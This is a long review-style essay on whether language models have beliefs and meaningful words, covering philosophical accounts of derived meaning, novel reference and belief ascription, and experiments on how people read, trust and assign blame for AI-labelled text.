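Representationalists think a belief is an internal state that has content and affects behaviour in the way beliefs do. Suppose a user tells a chatbot where she grew up, and the chatbot mentions the town later in the conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), an interpretationist might say that something in the system had formed and used a belief about the town. A representationalist might agree, but would also check whether an internal representation of the information helped produce the later sentence.

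Even an internal representation may not be enough for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standards of correctness. If *The Ferry Accounts* has no wedding, a user who imagines one in the story represents a wedding but makes no mistake. She would be mistaken only if she believed the story had one.

Interpretationists and many of their critics think that something can have beliefs without being conscious, though other people disagree. Lederman and Mahowald point out that spiders and fish have beliefs and desires on a wide range of views. Someone can therefore say that Claude believed something about Dawkins's novel without accepting his conclusion that Claude was conscious.

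### Libraries, photocopiers and random words

Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the view that language models have no beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this idea "bibliotechnism". If it is correct, any meaning in a model's output must be derived, like the meaning of a photocopy. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of a biography refers to the poet because the biographer used it to refer to him, even if nobody meant to copy the page.

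Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how these could have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with n-gram models, an older and much simpler kind of language model. An n-gram model chooses each word by looking only at the *n* − 1 words before it:

P(wordᵢ | wordᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

If *n* is 1,000, a run of 999 words will hardly ever have more than one continuation in the training text, so the model copies passages from that text, and its output is as meaningful as a photocopy of those passages.

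If *n* is 1, the model ignores context and draws single words at random. Each "Shakespeare" it produces still comes from a writer who used the name, so Lederman and Mahowald think it refers to the poet. But if the model produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. A model that looks back one word might write "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But only "wrote" connects "plays" to "Shakespeare", and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the model's longer sentences are meaningful.

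They then imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names chosen at random. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is meaningful even though it is false and perhaps no one has ever thought it. The program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new sentences can inherit meaning if the process that makes them is causally sensitive to the right feature of the training text. A rough test of this sensitivity is whether a model trained on text with the feature would reliably produce text with it, and a model trained on text without the feature would reliably produce text without it.

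They suggest that the right feature is intelligibility. It can't be grammar, because grammatical sentences can be nonsense, as in their example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Modern language models pass the rough test, since nearly everything they write is intelligible, and they would write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. Intelligible text can still be false, as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is.

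The same account helps with the worry that language models process fragments instead of whole words. A model that drew single letters at random would produce a jumble. One that chose each letter based on the previous nine might reliably produce real words, and Lederman and Mahowald would count this as evidence that the words were meaningful. They care about which features of the training text survive the process, whatever units it uses. If they are right, the names on Klein's list could refer to summer camps, and the sentences about them could be true, even if GPT-5 had no beliefs.

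### Two objections to inherited meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the definition of intelligibility faces a dilemma. Either understanding a string requires the reader and the producer to interpret it the same way, or it does not.

If a reader can understand a sentence without converging on its producer's interpretation, even an ant's trail can be intelligible, and an intelligible sentence would have only ersatz meaning. If understanding requires that convergence, a model's sentences are not intelligible at all, because a model without communicative intentions has no interpretation for the reader to converge on.

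A middle position is that a reader of a chatbot's answer could converge with the people whose usage the model learned from, just as the reader of a photocopied page converges with its author rather than the photocopier. Those people used "Shakespeare" for the poet and "born" for being born, and so does the reader. This reply is weaker for a new sentence, because no earlier writer had an interpretation of the whole sentence. But Lederman and Mahowald think the words get their meanings from the training text, and that intelligibility only holds them together.

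Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other objection returns to their imaginary community, which writes in English*, a language with the same word patterns as English but completely different meanings. They think that training a model on English* instead of English would change only intelligibility. Since the model would write the same sentences either way, they conclude that it does not respond to intelligibility.

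The example may not vary intelligibility in English, as it needs to. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by the conventions of English, whoever wrote it and whatever they meant. If the writers of English* produce the same strings as English writers, all their strings are intelligible in English too. The trained models would write identical sentences, but those sentences could still differ in meaning, as the word "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth, because they would inherit their meanings from different communities.

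On this defence, intelligibility belongs to strings regardless of who made them, so it contributes very little to meaning, and nearly everything depends on the causal history of the words. The defence therefore offers no new reason to reject Ostertag's view that a causal history is not enough without an intention to continue it.

### New names for old and new things

Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can't easily explain how a name invented by a model could refer to someone. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that the name refers to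 Robespierre. But if the task succeeded, nothing in the training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that text.

Lederman and Mahowald's other example is stronger. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and uses the names to describe it. The training text could not have contained names for these parts, because the picture did not exist until the model drew it. They call this the novel reference problem.

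If the model has no intentions, someone else's attitudes have to connect the new name with its object. These could be the attitudes of the people who rate answers in post-training. But models without post-training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that these models could perform the naming task well enough to give us equal reason to think the names they introduce refer.

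A model's new names seem unlikely to get their meaning from the designers' general purpose. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names meant anything.

Perhaps the name refers to Robespierre because the user who asked for it intends it to refer to whoever the rest of the text describes. To rule this out, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that feeds random prompts to a model and happens to produce their request. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though no one asked for the name. This judgement is much less secure than their original judgement, because someone who thinks the user's request mattered could reasonably say that the name refers to no one in the random case.

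In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that an AI system's words mean whatever would give an interpreter the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object with an imaginary frog that croaks only on nights before rain, making a sound like the English word "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog has not said anything. A theory that bases meaning on the reader's benefit has to explain why a new name coined by a chatbot is different from the croak.

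If the model has beliefs and intentions, it is easy to explain how a name it invents can refer to something. On Kripke's account, a speaker introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If ChatGPT intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, the name refers to him for the same reason that a novelist's private nickname for her editor refers to the editor. People who deny that models have intentions must either offer a new theory of how names begin or deny that the new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models' use of new names should make us somewhat more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

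How much more confident one should be depends on how sure one is that the names refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say none of them do. Lederman and Mahowald themselves have some sympathy for a compromise in which most of a model's text has derived meaning but its newly invented names have none. Stone and Stojnić would also have to add to their account, since they trace a word's identity to its history, and an invented name has hardly any history.

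The Robespierre example leaves a further doubt, because some of the details in ChatGPT's text also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who was born in the same century, sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the model had chosen Robespierre before it began to write, that choice would determine whom the text was about. But a system could also write a series of facts that fit together without having chosen anyone, and then it would have no intention about Robespierre for the name to express. The drawing is a better example because the name can refer to something on the screen.

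### Whether belief predicts what models do

Lederman and Mahowald also argue that language models have beliefs in a way that doesn't rely on new names. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for more about Lu. The model might answer that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of weights and word frequencies would be correct, but no one could use it to predict the answer. It is much easier to predict the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such professors.

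Explaining a model's answers by its beliefs can still work when the model makes some things up. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But the explanation fails if the model contradicts itself about everything, and an interpretationist would say that such a model has no beliefs. People also do things their beliefs don't explain, such as shivering and making slips of the tongue, but they still have beliefs because those beliefs explain so much of their other behaviour.

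When Lederman and Mahowald wrote, the evidence for consistency was patchy. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since measured consistency. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and 13 about what decision to make, such as whether to vote a player out of the game.

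Some of the decisions were bets. A bet that wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model that gives a player a 40% chance of being the werewolf should therefore accept a bet that wins two points, because 40% is more than 1/3.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted *z*, which runs from 0 to 1, as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they used this equation:

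logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β determine how strong the belief must be before the model acts on it, and how sharply its decisions change at that point. If the 16 answers were unrelated, knowing some of them would not help an observer predict the rest.

The researchers estimated *z* from the questions about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. This worked well for the most capable models. On a measure of how often the predictions ranked the answers correctly, where chance is 0.5, they scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They stayed accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit the equation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Many of these models also needed a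 stronger belief to say yes when the decision was framed as a bet, though the stakes were equivalent.

Interpretationists ask for this kind of success, in which one simple supposition predicts many different answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The sceptic might compare the 16 answers to 16 dials wired to one sensor, which would also agree with one another, but the best models adjusted to new stakes described in words, which dials can't do. A more serious limit is that the experiment covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. An opinion about whether a story has already ended is harder to test this way.

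An interpreter must also choose which beliefs to ascribe. Frankish compares a chatbot to a chess program, playing a game in which the moves are replies and the aim is to reply suitably. An interpreter who follows him might say that the chatbot believes "Cut the last page" is a good reply, and ascribe no belief about the page. As long as the chatbot only talks, this predicts the same behaviour as ascribing the belief that the last page is unnecessary. If the chatbot can also edit the file, and deletes the last page when the user asks it to remove whatever is unnecessary, the belief about the page becomes the simpler explanation. Smolin and Wilder's results similarly favour beliefs about the subject matter, because one estimate of how likely a player is to be the werewolf predicted reports, votes and bets.

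### What is inside the model

A representationalist will want to know what produces this consistency. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet important conditions for representation on four kinds of theory, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

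On an informational theory, a state represents bats if it carries information about bats. A causal theory requires the right causal connection between the state and bats. On a structural theory, states represent things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as with the dots on a map. On a teleosemantic theory, the state must also have the function of representing, a condition that Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training can satisfy.

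Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that a system without senses cannot represent the world. The objection is weaker than it looks, because none of the four theories makes senses a condition of representation. A state could carry information about bats that came from zoologists' writing, and a set of states could match the relations among cities the system has never seen. Anyone who insists on senses therefore has to add that requirement and defend it.

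Researchers have also found internal states that function partly like intentions. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A feature for "rabbit" (a pattern of activity that researchers can identify) became active before Claude wrote the first word of that line. It then influenced the choice of the other words so that the line could end with "rabbit".

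This counts against the claim that a model which produces one token at a time cannot plan beyond the next token. It is also relevant to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a person's implicit intention consists in a thought that explains what she says. The rabbit feature did explain what Claude wrote, but a plan to end a line with a certain word is not yet an intention to tell a reader something about rabbits.

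### Beliefs that readers ascribe out of habit

A sceptic may grant all this and still object that the ordinary user has no basis for saying that the chatbot believes the last page is unnecessary. The user has not read Smolin and Wilder or checked for internal representations. On the sceptic's account, she says it because fluent, helpful text makes people think of a mind, and she would have said the same of a more articulate ELIZA. This habit would have led her to say it whether or not the chatbot had beliefs.

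If the habit really is that insensitive, her readiness to ascribe a belief is no evidence that the chatbot has one. The sceptic has then shown that she lacks a good reason for ascribing the belief, but not that she is wrong. Interpretationists can accept this, because they hold that the belief is real if supposing it explains the chatbot's behaviour well, and an explanation found by habit can still be good. She could also gain a reason later, by noticing that ascribing the belief lets her correctly predict what the chatbot says about the second-last page.

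Two other debunking arguments concern the model rather than the reader. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine both in *Deflating Deflationism* and find neither decisive. One is that language models fail on some slight variations of tasks they seem to have mastered. In the same way, if a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should doubt that she understands arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have causes other than a lack of understanding. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they received the word in fragments and had no direct access to its letters, which makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

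The other argument appeals to how a model works or how it came about. Someone might say that the model was only predicting the next token, so there is no need to suppose it believed anything. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this argument succeeds only if that explanation competes with one that cites beliefs, and is the better of the two. They doubt that such explanations usually compete. Nobody thinks that a description of someone's nerve cells shows she had no reason for what she did. And predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself require reasoning.

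They also think that prediction is often the worse explanation, because it fits any output and so doesn't help us anticipate what the model will do next. This objection is fair to the bare statement that a model predicts tokens, but less so to explanations that cite particular facts about training. Suppose a chatbot admits that an essay file failed to open, but only when it receives an error message. Its training on such messages may explain the admission better than supposing that it noticed the essay was missing.

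Grzankowski and colleagues accept that debunking may work against claims that models are conscious. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions without having any experiences itself. They think beliefs and desires are different, because on some plausible accounts having them requires much less.

On their own view, which they call modest inflationism, if people readily apply the word "belief" to chatbots, that is some evidence about what the word means, and a theory of belief should depart from ordinary use only for a good reason. Science does sometimes correct ordinary use. For example, kelp looks like a plant but is not one. But the everyday idea of a plant still helped biologists work out which group of organisms to study.

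One proposal is that models may have beliefs in a lean sense, meaning internal states that have content and play the basic role of beliefs, perhaps without the self-awareness or feeling that accompany human ones. A user who says that the chatbot believes the last page is unnecessary could be right in this sense. If she also means that it would be disappointed to see the page stay, the proposal does not support that further claim.

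### Which thing has the belief

Even if the user is right that something believes the last page is unnecessary, it is not obvious what holds that belief. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) observes that the "I" in a chatbot's answer could refer to a model, a service, a session or a character. Anyone who infers a mental state from such an answer therefore must say what they think has it.

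Shanahan (2024, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*) thinks it is misleading to say that the bare model has beliefs, because it is so passive, though one may speak of the knowledge encoded in it. A chatbot built around the model at least does something, and he finds talk of belief increasingly appropriate as the system around the model becomes more sophisticated.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets aside the question of whether chatbots have genuine beliefs and speaks of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He then asks which thing has these quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin consider his candidates and add characters, which they call personas, to the list. The table gives the main difficulty for each candidate.

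| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and architecture that all conversations share | It behaves too differently in different conversations to have one consistent set of beliefs |
| Hardware | The chips that run the model | One conversation may move between cities, and one chip may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in a single conversation | A user can prompt it to change character halfway through |
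| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the company switches models during it | The new model may not share the old one's plans |
| Persona | A stable character, such as the helpful assistant | Many of the characters a model can play are too fleeting to recognise again |

Chalmers favours the thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the weights persist through a conversation, and that users who feel they are talking to one companion are therefore under an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism about characters, meaning that the character is a projection in the user's mind and has no beliefs or desires.

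Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that much more than the transcript carries over. As a model reads and writes, its attention mechanism stores information about each token and retrieves it later. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicts the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 links to the previous 100. A plan to end a line with "rabbit", for example, can persist through these links.

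They prefer the virtual instance to the thread for the same reason. If the company switched models after Claude had written "His hunger", the new model would receive the words but not the stored plan. It would have to make its own plan, and might continue "grew into a lifelong habit". When the same model moves to a different server, it processes the transcript again and ends up in almost exactly the same state.

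They also think that personas deserve more attention. Christina Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and recorded the models' internal activity. In that activity, the roles differed mainly in how far they were from the model's usual helpful assistant. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a pattern inside a model that marks statements as true or false can depend on the character the model is playing. If so, the question of what the model believes may have no answer unless we specify the character.

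Smolin and Wilder directly compared the model with single conversations. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped somewhat to predict decisions that followed another, so the instances had a good deal in common. But answers from the same instance usually predicted its decisions better.

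Suppose the user uploads *The Ferry Accounts* again the next day, in a new conversation, and the chatbot calls the last page essential. If the model is the believer, it has contradicted itself. If each conversation has its own believer, the user has no more reason to complain of inconsistency than if two editors had disagreed.

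## Experiments on how people read machine-written text

Experimenters can study what readers attribute to a chatbot by showing two groups the same text, telling each group it came from a different source, and comparing their responses. They can also ask people directly what they think a chatbot is capable of, or vary the description of a chatbot and see whether people's judgements change.

### Sentences with an AI label

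The preprint *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated* reports two experiments. In the first, participants read sentences presented as the output of an AI system. They believed what the sentences stated even if they thought the source was unreliable, and they accepted what the sentences presupposed. In the second, the source was an unreliable person, and participants responded in much the same way. The preprint suggests that people may reason about machine-written language just as they do about human language.

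Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its presupposition. "The narrator's sister sold the boat" states that she sold it and presupposes that the narrator has a sister. "The narrator's sister didn't sell the boat" and "Did the narrator's sister sell the boat?" have the same presupposition. Readers who haven't been told that the narrator has a sister usually assume that there is one. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation.

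Accommodation bears on reference because "the narrator's sister" can refer to someone only if the narrator has a sister, so readers who accept that presupposition also accept that the phrase refers to someone. ChatGPT's remarks to Guinzburg about the description of Instagram in her essay presupposed that the essay contained one. Someone who had not read the essay would probably have accepted this and taken the words to refer to a real passage.

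But people can accept a presupposition without accepting a new referent. "She has stopped smoking" presupposes only that someone already under discussion used to smoke. People can also accept a presupposition just to follow a text, as readers of novels do. *Presupposition* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accepting presupposed information from coming to believe it.

The preprint's results are also compatible with opposing theories of machine meaning. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz account, readers would accept that the sister exists because they imagine a competent speaker, who would not mention a nonexistent sister. Koch, who thinks a model's words can refer, would also expect readers to accept that she exists. The results do count against the idea that an AI label makes people stop treating a text as language.

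People might respond the same way to unreliable machines and unreliable humans, but for different reasons. They might accept that there is a sister when a person tells the story because storytellers know their own stories, and when a chatbot does because its summaries are usually right about such details. A sentence about the source could help separate these explanations. Readers can easily accept "My sister sold the boat" from a careless person, but in a chatbot's answer they have to decide whether "my sister" refers to anyone.

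Bródy, Rouillard and Asherov report a similar pattern in a preliminary study. People who knew that AI had generated a text treated it much like human language, though they trusted it somewhat less. The researchers conclude that laws requiring companies to disclose the source of AI-generated text will not be enough to manage risks such as misinformation.

Labelling text as AI-generated may not make it much less persuasive. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that people still believed political messages with an AI label. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with a language model made participants less confident in conspiracy theories, whether they thought they were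 talking to a person or an AI. These people must have understood the arguments to find them persuasive, but they could have understood them without having any view about whether the source meant them.

The lower trust that Bródy and colleagues found could reflect a dislike of machines or an expectation that they make more mistakes. *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes an experiment that would help distinguish these explanations. Participants judge whether general-knowledge statements are true, then choose between conflicting answers from a person and an AI system. Some learn that the AI is more accurate, some learn that the person is, and the rest learn nothing about accuracy. If people follow an accurate person more readily than an equally accurate AI, the "human" or "AI" label must affect more than how accurate they think the source is.

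### Irony or misunderstanding

People can believe a sentence without considering what its author intended, but they have to consider intent to recognize irony. If someone says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and a friend replies "You eat so healthily!", the reply is ironic only if the friend did not mean it literally.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed exchanges like this one to 59 native Mandarin speakers with an average age of 23. They told 29 participants that the replies came from an AI companion and the other 30 that they came from a person, though the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. Each participant read 40 exchanges in which the reply did not fit the remark before it and 40 in which it did, as when the speaker had eaten salad all day.

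Participants later reread the exchanges and judged whether the literal meaning of each reply fitted the remark. If it did not, they chose irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else as the explanation. Participants who thought a person had written the replies chose irony 842 times and misunderstanding 177 times, compared with 634 and 455 times for those who thought an AI companion had written them. Irony was still the most common explanation for the AI's replies, and when participants chose it, both groups were about equally likely to see the reply as sarcastic rather than humorous.

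The task separates the meaning of the words from the intention behind them. To call the reply about healthy eating ironic or mistaken, participants first had to give its words their ordinary meaning and notice that they did not suit a day of fried chicken. Across both groups, participants disagreed with the researchers on only about 3% of trials about whether the literal meaning fitted. So the AI label affected what intention people saw behind the words, but apparently not what they took the words to mean. But the instructions asked for a literal meaning, so participants might have supplied one even if they thought the text had none.

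Rao and colleagues treat "misunderstanding" as a sign that participants saw an unintended error, but we can't tell from the answers whether participants attributed a belief to the companion. Someone who says the companion misunderstood the remark about chicken may think it believed the speaker had eaten something else. Or she may mean only that the program went wrong, as people do when they say a phone misheard them.

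The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity with EEG, which measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. An ironic word usually produces a rise in voltage that begins about half a second after it appears, called the P600, which researchers link to the effort of reinterpreting the word. The difference between ironic and literal replies was 0.62 microvolts when participants thought a person had written them and 0.35 when they thought an AI had. A difference in the first 300 milliseconds was also smaller when participants thought an AI had written the replies.

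Rao and colleagues think the P600 was smaller because participants put less effort into finding an intention behind the AI's replies. But within the AI group, the P600 was also smaller for people who had rated AI as more sincere or trustworthy, and the researchers suggest that these people recovered the meaning more easily. We therefore can't tell from a smaller P600 whether someone found an intention easily or hardly looked for one. Participants' explanations are better evidence of what they ascribed to the AI.

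The scripted replies may also have seemed unnatural. Rao and colleagues suggest that participants might have called an awkward reply a misunderstanding when it came from an AI, but been too polite to do so when it came from a person. In an earlier study by Utsumi and colleagues, people rated irony from a much simpler computer system about as intentional as irony from a person. Rao and colleagues suspect that people respond automatically to simple systems but think harder about the intentions of sophisticated ones. The studies' different materials and designs could also explain the different results.

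In earlier work, Rao and colleagues found that when a label led readers to think a language model had written a text, they had a weaker brain response to words that made no sense in context but a stronger response to grammatical errors. The readers seem to have expected the model to be unreliable about facts but good at grammar.

### Looking at blocks

Whether people believe they are dealing with a machine might matter less when its behaviour strongly suggests a request. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, tested this online with 160 people. Participants imagined building something with a virtual character who looked at blocks on the screen. They decided whether the character was asking for a block or just inspecting the blocks.

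In one half of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the character's eye movements came from human data. In the other half, they said that an AI had generated them. The table shows how often participants gave the character a block.

| Character's gaze | Supposedly AI-generated | Supposedly based on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Makes eye contact and looks twice at the same block | 98% | 97% |
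| Makes eye contact but looks at different blocks | 77% | 77% |
| Looks twice at the same block without eye contact | 60% | 61% |
| Does neither | 41% | 40% |

Participants' beliefs about the source had no reliable overall effect. Hechler and colleagues emphasise a statistical interaction, in which people were 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points more likely to see a request in the two ambiguous kinds of gaze if they believed the movements were human. This is very weak evidence that the belief mattered, because neither difference was reliable when the researchers tested it directly, and the interaction disappeared when they analysed each half of the experiment separately.

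The comparison was also milder than one between a person and a machine, because even participants who believed the eye movements came from human data had no reason to think a person was looking at them. By contrast, the character's visible behaviour changed the proportion of "give" responses by more than 50 percentage points. If text works similarly, a reply that directly addresses the user's request might suggest an intention even to someone who knows a machine produced it. But participants had to treat each gaze as either a request or an inspection, so the experiment cannot show how many of them thought the character wanted a block.

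### Knowledge, beliefs and feelings

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning, memory and knowing, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. On a separate question, 43% of participants said that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences. The others allowed for at least some possibility that it did, although half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or less.

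The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They could change each answer after seeing advice that they thought came from ChatGPT. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers. When it contradicted those answers, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

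People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence followed its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience followed it somewhat less often. Ratings of consciousness had a slight negative correlation with following advice (−0.10), and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were more likely to say they trusted it in general (a correlation of 0.25). People's stated trust in a chatbot can therefore differ from how they act on its advice.

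Colombatto and colleagues measured people's opinions of ChatGPT but did not try to change them, so they could not establish that crediting it with intelligence makes people follow its advice. People who had already found ChatGPT useful might have both rated it as intelligent and followed its advice. The questions were also about facts, and attributing feelings to ChatGPT might matter more when the advice is about relationships.

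In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's opinions of language models. They showed 470 Americans either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The three videos drew on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental and bodily capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among those who watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and it appeared again nine months later in a new group of 604 people.

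Chen and colleagues grouped capacities that tended to receive similar ratings. Their cognitive group included "knowing things", remembering, reasoning and doing computations, while their emotional group included "holding beliefs", "having intentions" and "having thoughts" along with feelings. In the second study, which used five capacities from each group, the cognitive capacities averaged 5.22 out of 7 and the emotional ones 2.19.

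This combination is surprising because philosophers usually think that anyone who knows something also believes it. Participants may have used "know" loosely, as when someone says that her phone knows where she is. Or "holding beliefs" may have reminded them of religious and political convictions. Either way, a person who says that a chatbot knows the capital of Spain may not agree that it believes Madrid is the capital. How readily people appear to ascribe thoughts to chatbots could therefore depend heavily on which of these words a questionnaire uses.

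The second study also tested whether the videos affected how people used a model's answers. Participants answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but also that scuba diving was completely banned in the area.

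Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it was not. Readers must give words a meaning to notice a contradiction, so the drop suggests that participants read Theta's responses as statements about Port Royal and the other subjects. The 62% also gives some support to Ostertag's warning that readers of generated text overlook contradictions. It does not show how many they overlooked, because each question had only two possible answers and a participant who saw the contradiction might still have guessed the same answer as Theta.

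The companion video did not make people rely on Theta more. Overall agreement was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason. The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities, which may have had opposite effects on reliance. The machine video had no reliable effect on ratings of mental capacities, but people who watched it agreed with Theta's inconsistent responses only 57% of the time.

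Using Theta's responses also affected what some people attributed to language models. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for people who gave their ratings before using the responses and 5.41 for people who gave them afterward. Among those who had watched the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Theta wrote fluently throughout, so more than fluency seems to have influenced these participants. But Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference when they combined everyone who had watched a video.

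### Grammar and blame

How people describe an AI system may also influence what readers ascribe to it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France," the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that such sentences may encourage people to see an intentional agent. It also introduces the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike text, much as people see faces in clouds. Both ideas are theoretical proposals, and according to the review, grammar may strengthen the habit of seeing a mind in text without causing it.

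There is more evidence about how grammar affects blame. In 2011 Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a restaurant accident. Some read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" as she reached for a napkin, and others read that "the candle toppled." The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage. Other researchers found that people assigned more responsibility to radon gas or obesity when a text made it the agent of an action. Hardly anyone thinks radon has intentions, so people can hold something responsible without believing it has a mind.

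*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applied this approach to a fictional story about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. People followed its advice about a home cure for a cold, several of them went to hospital, and one died. Students at the University of South Carolina read one of two versions. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other version described Dr. A.I. as an instrument the company had created, and the recommendation as something Dr. A.I. had generated. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100. The analysis included 122 students.

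Students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 on average in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. The researchers argue that these averages are misleading because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. In their statistical model, the agent version raised this rating among students with little experience of AI, but not among those with more. The evidence for this difference was modest (*p* = 0.032). Students with more experience also held the AI less responsible in general. The average rating was 60 in the least experienced quarter and 34 in the most experienced quarter.

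The researchers conclude that the wording works by making people think of the AI as human, and that experience protects people against this. Students also completed a questionnaire about how readily they see human qualities in animals, machines and nature, but their scores did not help predict how much responsibility they gave the AI, which counts against this explanation. The result for the company is also hard to interpret, because the statistical model indicated that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version, at 72 compared with 69.

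The two versions also differed in content. The agent version referred to what Dr. A.I. "knew" about its users, while the instrument version referred to the company's data. Any effect of the wording could therefore have come from the mention of knowledge rather than from making Dr. A.I. the subject of the sentence.

Research on robots offers some evidence that experience matters. Tobias Kopp and colleagues found that factory workers thought a robot was more humanlike when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during lunch than when they read that "UR-5 is switched to idle mode". They did not find this effect among technology students, who may have known more about robots. But the two studies used somewhat different methods, so experience might not explain the difference.

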